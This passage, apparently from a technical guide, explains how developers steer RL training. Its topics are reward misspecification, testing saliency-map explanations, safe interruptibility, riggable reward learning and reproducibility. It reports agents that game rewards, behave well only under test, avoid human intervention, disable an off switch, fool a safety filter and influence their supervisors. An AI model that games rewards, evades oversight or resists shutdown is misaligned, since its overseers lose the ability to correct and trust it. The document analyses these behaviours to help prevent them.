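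A more basic and more worrying error was that, in 16 of the 30 cases, the best policy under the submitted reward function was not the intended one in at least some layouts. One expert gave the agent 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The ranking looks reasonable, but an agent that stands at the water and keeps drinking collects 0.3 at every step. If the food is nine steps away, the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty again, so it earns more reward by staying and drinking forever. A developer watching the reward curve would see a steady positive reward. Most experts (83%) chose their numbers by judging how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time.

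All of this evidence comes from one simple task, and the experts changed their rewards between runs rather than during them. A reward tuned during a run could be even more narrowly fitted, because the developer adjusts it to one agent at one stage of training.

### Measures the developer does not watch

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two rewards, one that measures true performance on the task and one that helps the agent learn, which the developer can adjust like any other setting. Their true measure was easy to write down, but a larger project needs several. The developer should leave some of these unchecked until the end, because anyone who consults a measure at every decision will start tuning towards it.

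The final test should also include situations that the developer did not have in mind. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a method that searches for environments in which the current reward leads to bad behaviour. In one of these, a simulated car crashed on a nearly empty road with two other vehicles. A developer using a rule of thumb to choose difficult scenes would have missed it. The search helped to recover a good reward function faster than picking environments at random or by difficulty, although the experiment used simulated designers.

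Even an independent score can fail to measure what matters. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward functions, trains agents with them and then revises the functions. On tasks where a simulated humanoid robot had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 trained policies reached more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. Two of the researchers watched recordings and judged all nine unnatural. Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked on the spot scored about as well. In another task, a robot arm that scored well at scratching a patient's itch at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms.

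The study had only two raters, both of whom had worked on the benchmark. But the contact force doesn't depend on their opinion, and people can't judge that kind of quantity from video. Ratings of whether the agent had completed its task correlated fairly well with the benchmark for simple manipulation (0.78) but poorly for the assistive robots (0.36) and the humanoids (0.26). The unwatched measures should therefore include direct records of possible harms. For the drones, these might be near-collisions and the number of calls dropped during a handover.

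A developer could also check a proposed reward against people's preferences before using it. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a measure of how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences between patterns of behaviour. The paper warns that the result may mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they believe.

### Acting on a wrong explanation

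A saliency map is a heatmap laid over the image an agent sees. The software blurs or masks part of the image, or calculates the effect of changing it slightly, and colours that part according to how much the agent's output changes. Because these maps are easy to read, people can accept explanations based on them without testing them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents that rested on saliency maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of what the agent had learned, and only three came with any further test.

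Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations. They used versions of Atari games in which they could move objects around, so the agent saw a properly rendered screen instead of a blurred one.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a good strategy is to open a tunnel through the wall and get the ball behind it. The map was bright around the tunnel, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If so, the tunnel should stay bright wherever it is. But when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel became brighter on the right and dimmer on the left, and moving the ball and paddle too did not restore the pattern.

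The second test used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player. The researchers froze the score, made it count down, reset it to zero at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes affected the agent's reward to different degrees, mostly because it died early, but the map hardly changed. The map correctly showed that the score mattered to the agent, but not how it mattered.

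The third explanation was that the agent avoids enemies because it notices them when they come close. Over 1,000 frames, an enemy's brightness had no consistent relation to its distance. Moving the enemies nearer or further away also made almost no difference, with correlations between −0.06 and 0.04.

These tests show that the explanation doesn't follow from the map, but they don't always show that the explanation is false. Atrey and colleagues measured how bright the enemies were on the map, not whether the Amidar agent dodged them, so the agent may still avoid enemies well. They also studied only agents trained with A2C on two games.

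The remedy is to turn the explanation into a prediction and test it before changing the run. Atrey and colleagues suggest stating that a particular feature is salient, so the agent has learned a particular representation, which results in a particular behaviour. Suppose a saliency map for a camera drone highlights the car park. One explanation might be that the drone has learned to recognise crowds, and so flies to wherever people gather. The developer can load a checkpoint into the simulator, move the crowd to the other side of the simulated area and change nothing else. If the drone still flies to the car park, it has learned the location rather than how to recognise crowds, and increasing its reward for each phone is unlikely to help.

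The test has to change only the feature in question. If the developer also moved the drone's starting point, a different flight path could result from either change. Atrey and colleagues call a test that changes more than the intended feature a "fat-hand" intervention.

Even an imperfect test can help a lot. Suppose 60% of a tool's explanations are right, and a test confirms 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 explanations, the test confirms 54 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 87% of the confirmed explanations are right. The test uses a copy of the agent, so training can continue or pause in the meantime.

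### When the agent learns from being overridden

Some interventions become part of the agent's experience. Suppose an agent takes an action, receives a reward of 1 and arrives in a new state where its best action is worth 10. Before it can take that action, a supervisor takes over and makes it do something worth 2. With γ at 0.9, the two standard algorithms move their estimate of the first action towards different targets:

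Q-learning: 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10

SARSA: 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

SARSA learns from the action carried out, so the override lowers the value of the step that led to it. If supervisors override the agent on a fraction q of its visits, SARSA's average target is 10 − 7.2q. If another route is worth 9, the agent will start to prefer it once q exceeds about 14%. It has then learned to avoid places where people intervene. When the override is better than what the agent would have done, the agent can instead learn to seek help.

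In *Safely interruptible agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) aimed to prevent both. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if the policy it learns after arbitrarily many steps has the same expected value whether or not interruptions occur during training. They proved that Q-learning already meets this condition and that SARSA does with a small change.

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) analyses one such change, made to SARSA. After each step, the altered algorithm draws the next action from the agent's own policy and uses that action's value in the update, even if a supervisor made the agent take a different one. In the example, an agent that would have chosen its best action gets a target of 10. Altered SARSA still learns on-policy, from actions that its current policy would choose. Whether overrides affect what an algorithm learns depends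 on which next action goes into the update. Earlier researchers had instead supposed that Q-learning is unaffected because it is off-policy.

To compare the algorithms, Langlois and Everitt built a task with a loophole. The agent chooses whether to do the task in reality or in a simulation, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other. Doing the task properly earns 2 in reality and 0 in the simulation, while exploiting the loophole earns 3 in reality and 1 in the simulation. When the agent enters reality, a supervisor first simulates its policy. If the simulated agent exploits the loophole, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent receives −3. The comparison included evolution strategies, a method that tries variations of a policy and moves towards those with the highest total reward. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The average rewards in the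 last column follow from the rules of the task.

| Algorithm | Prefers | In the simulation | In reality | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and altered SARSA | Reality | Exploits the loophole | Tries to exploit it and the supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Ordinary SARSA | Simulation | Exploits the loophole | Tries to exploit it and the supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Does the job properly | Exploits the loophole | 2.7 |

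The agent with the highest reward behaves well only under test. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and altered SARSA are preferable despite their low rewards, because these algorithms make the fault in the reward obvious to the supervisor. Population-based training, which copies the agents with the best scores, could also favour agents that avoid interventions if interventions affect those scores, even when each agent learns by Q-learning.

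### What safe interruptibility assumes

The proofs assume that the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and interruptions can prevent this. If a supervisor always turns the drone back before it reaches a certain street, the drone's estimates for that street never improve. Langlois and Everitt point out that occasionally taking random actions, the usual method, does not guarantee enough exploration when someone else can replace those actions. Their proofs also cover Q-tables, not neural networks, and describe what the agent eventually learns, which may be far from what it has learned when a run stops after 20,000 steps.

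The program also has to record the action the drone actually took. Suppose the drone is about to fly east and a supervisor sends it north. The program should store "north" with the result. If it stores "east" instead, Q-learning will attribute the result of flying north to flying east.

Other interventions work through the reward. In Abel and colleagues' version of action pruning, for example, a Q-learning agent learns from the penalty for a blocked action as it would from any other reward. The developer should therefore decide whether the agent ought to learn from each intervention, and record the action and reward accordingly.

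Ignoring overrides also has drawbacks. In another test, the agent could collect a small reward by moving over a bottle of whisky, but many of its later moves then became random. Q-learning and altered SARSA drank the whisky because they ignored the difference between the actions they chose and the actions that were carried out. Ordinary SARSA and evolution strategies avoided it. In a test with an off switch, however, ordinary SARSA and evolution strategies disabled the switch, while Q-learning and altered SARSA left it alone. A drone that ignores a supervisor's corrections may, for the same reason, ignore a damaged rotor that sends it off course.

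### Influencing the person who steers

An override changes what the agent does. If people's responses also determine the agent's reward, the agent may gain by influencing those responses. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues analysed this problem in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* (2020).

Suppose a drone has to learn from one of two supervisors whether its job is to cover the car park or the stadium. The car park is easy to cover and would give it a reward of 10, while the stadium is hard and would give it 4. One supervisor always answers "car park" and the other always answers "stadium". If each is equally likely to respond, the drone's expected reward is 7. If it takes a detour that reduces its reward by 2 but ensures that the first supervisor responds, its expected reward is 8. The drone therefore gains by taking the detour, even though it learns nothing from it about where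 people need a signal.

Armstrong and colleagues define two conditions that rule this out. One is that the learning process is "unriggable", meaning the agent's behaviour cannot change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over everything it might learn. The drone's process is riggable because the detour raises the chance of "car park" from 50% to 100%.

A process is "uninfluenceable" if the answer depends only on facts about the environment, which the agent can discover but not alter. This is stricter than requiring that the agent cannot shift the odds of each answer. If each supervisor had settled on an answer by tossing a coin, the drone could not shift the odds, but its choice of supervisor could still change the answer. The process would meet the stricter condition if both supervisors took their answer from a count, made before take-off, of where people had lost their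 signal.

The argument doesn't directly apply when a developer adjusts the learning rate or the exploration rate without rewarding the agent for it. These changes don't alter the agent's goal, so it has no easier goal to steer towards. The argument applies more closely when the developer changes the reward function in response to the agent's behaviour, because the reward then depends partly on what the agent did earlier. Even then, an ordinary learning algorithm would have to connect the behaviour with the later change. In the earlier example, the developer's correction took effect 6,300 steps after the diagnosis began. Even with γ as high as 0.999, a reward that far ahead counts for only about 0.2% of its value, and the drones' episodes end every 2,000 steps. The risk grows if the developer responds within an episode, or if the agent can plan over long periods and knows how the developer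 tends to react.

Steering can make the result worse through selection, even without any planning by the agent. A developer who repeatedly rolls back the runs that look bad and continues the ones that look good is selecting policies by appearance, much as evolution strategies select them by total reward. After many rounds, the surviving policy may look good on the dashboard whether or not it is good. More generally, training against a monitor can make the monitor less informative. For example, an agent described by Langlois and Everitt learned to produce inputs that fooled the filter meant to block its dangerous actions.

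To keep steering from making the result worse, developers can base reward changes on facts the agent can't affect, and choose between branches using tests that weren't used for steering. If they use a monitor to correct the agent, they need a different one to check the result.

### Repeating a steered run

Other people can check for these problems only if they can repeat the run, and published reports often omit details needed to do that, even when nobody steered the training. Knox and colleagues closely examined ten papers on autonomous driving and found that only one fully described its reward function, discount factor, time step and rules for ending an episode. Any of these may change during a steered run, so the report would need to describe each version.

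| What to keep | Why a repeat needs it |
|---|---|
| Code, software versions, environment and full definition of the task | Small differences can change what the agent learns |
| Random seeds, and checkpoints that include the replay buffer and the state of the random number generator | The repeat has to draw the same random numbers from the same point |
| Every change, with its training step and the value the program applied | The requested value and the applied value may differ |
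| Every action that a person took in the agent's place | The agent learned from these, and another person would act differently |
| The full inputs and replies of any language-model controller | Its provider may withdraw or update the model |
| Abandoned branches and the training steps they used | Without them, the surviving run looks cheaper and more successful than it was |
| What the developer saw, and the reason for each change | Others need these to apply the method to a new run |

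Language-model controllers make training runs harder to reproduce. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* rebuilt 14 published methods for designing rewards but could not guarantee complete fidelity, partly because some of the language models the originals used are no longer available. Storing a model's replies lets someone repeat an old run exactly, but not find out what the controller would have done in a new one.

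The same limit applies to human decisions. Suppose the developer raised the drone's exploration rate at step 12,300. In a repeat with a new random seed, the drone might find the stadium at step 3,000, and replaying the logged change at step 12,300 would disturb a policy that was already good. To test whether the method works in general, others need the rule behind the change, such as "double the exploration rate if the number of connected phones has not risen for a whole episode". They can apply that rule to 20 new runs, leave another 20 alone and compare the agents.
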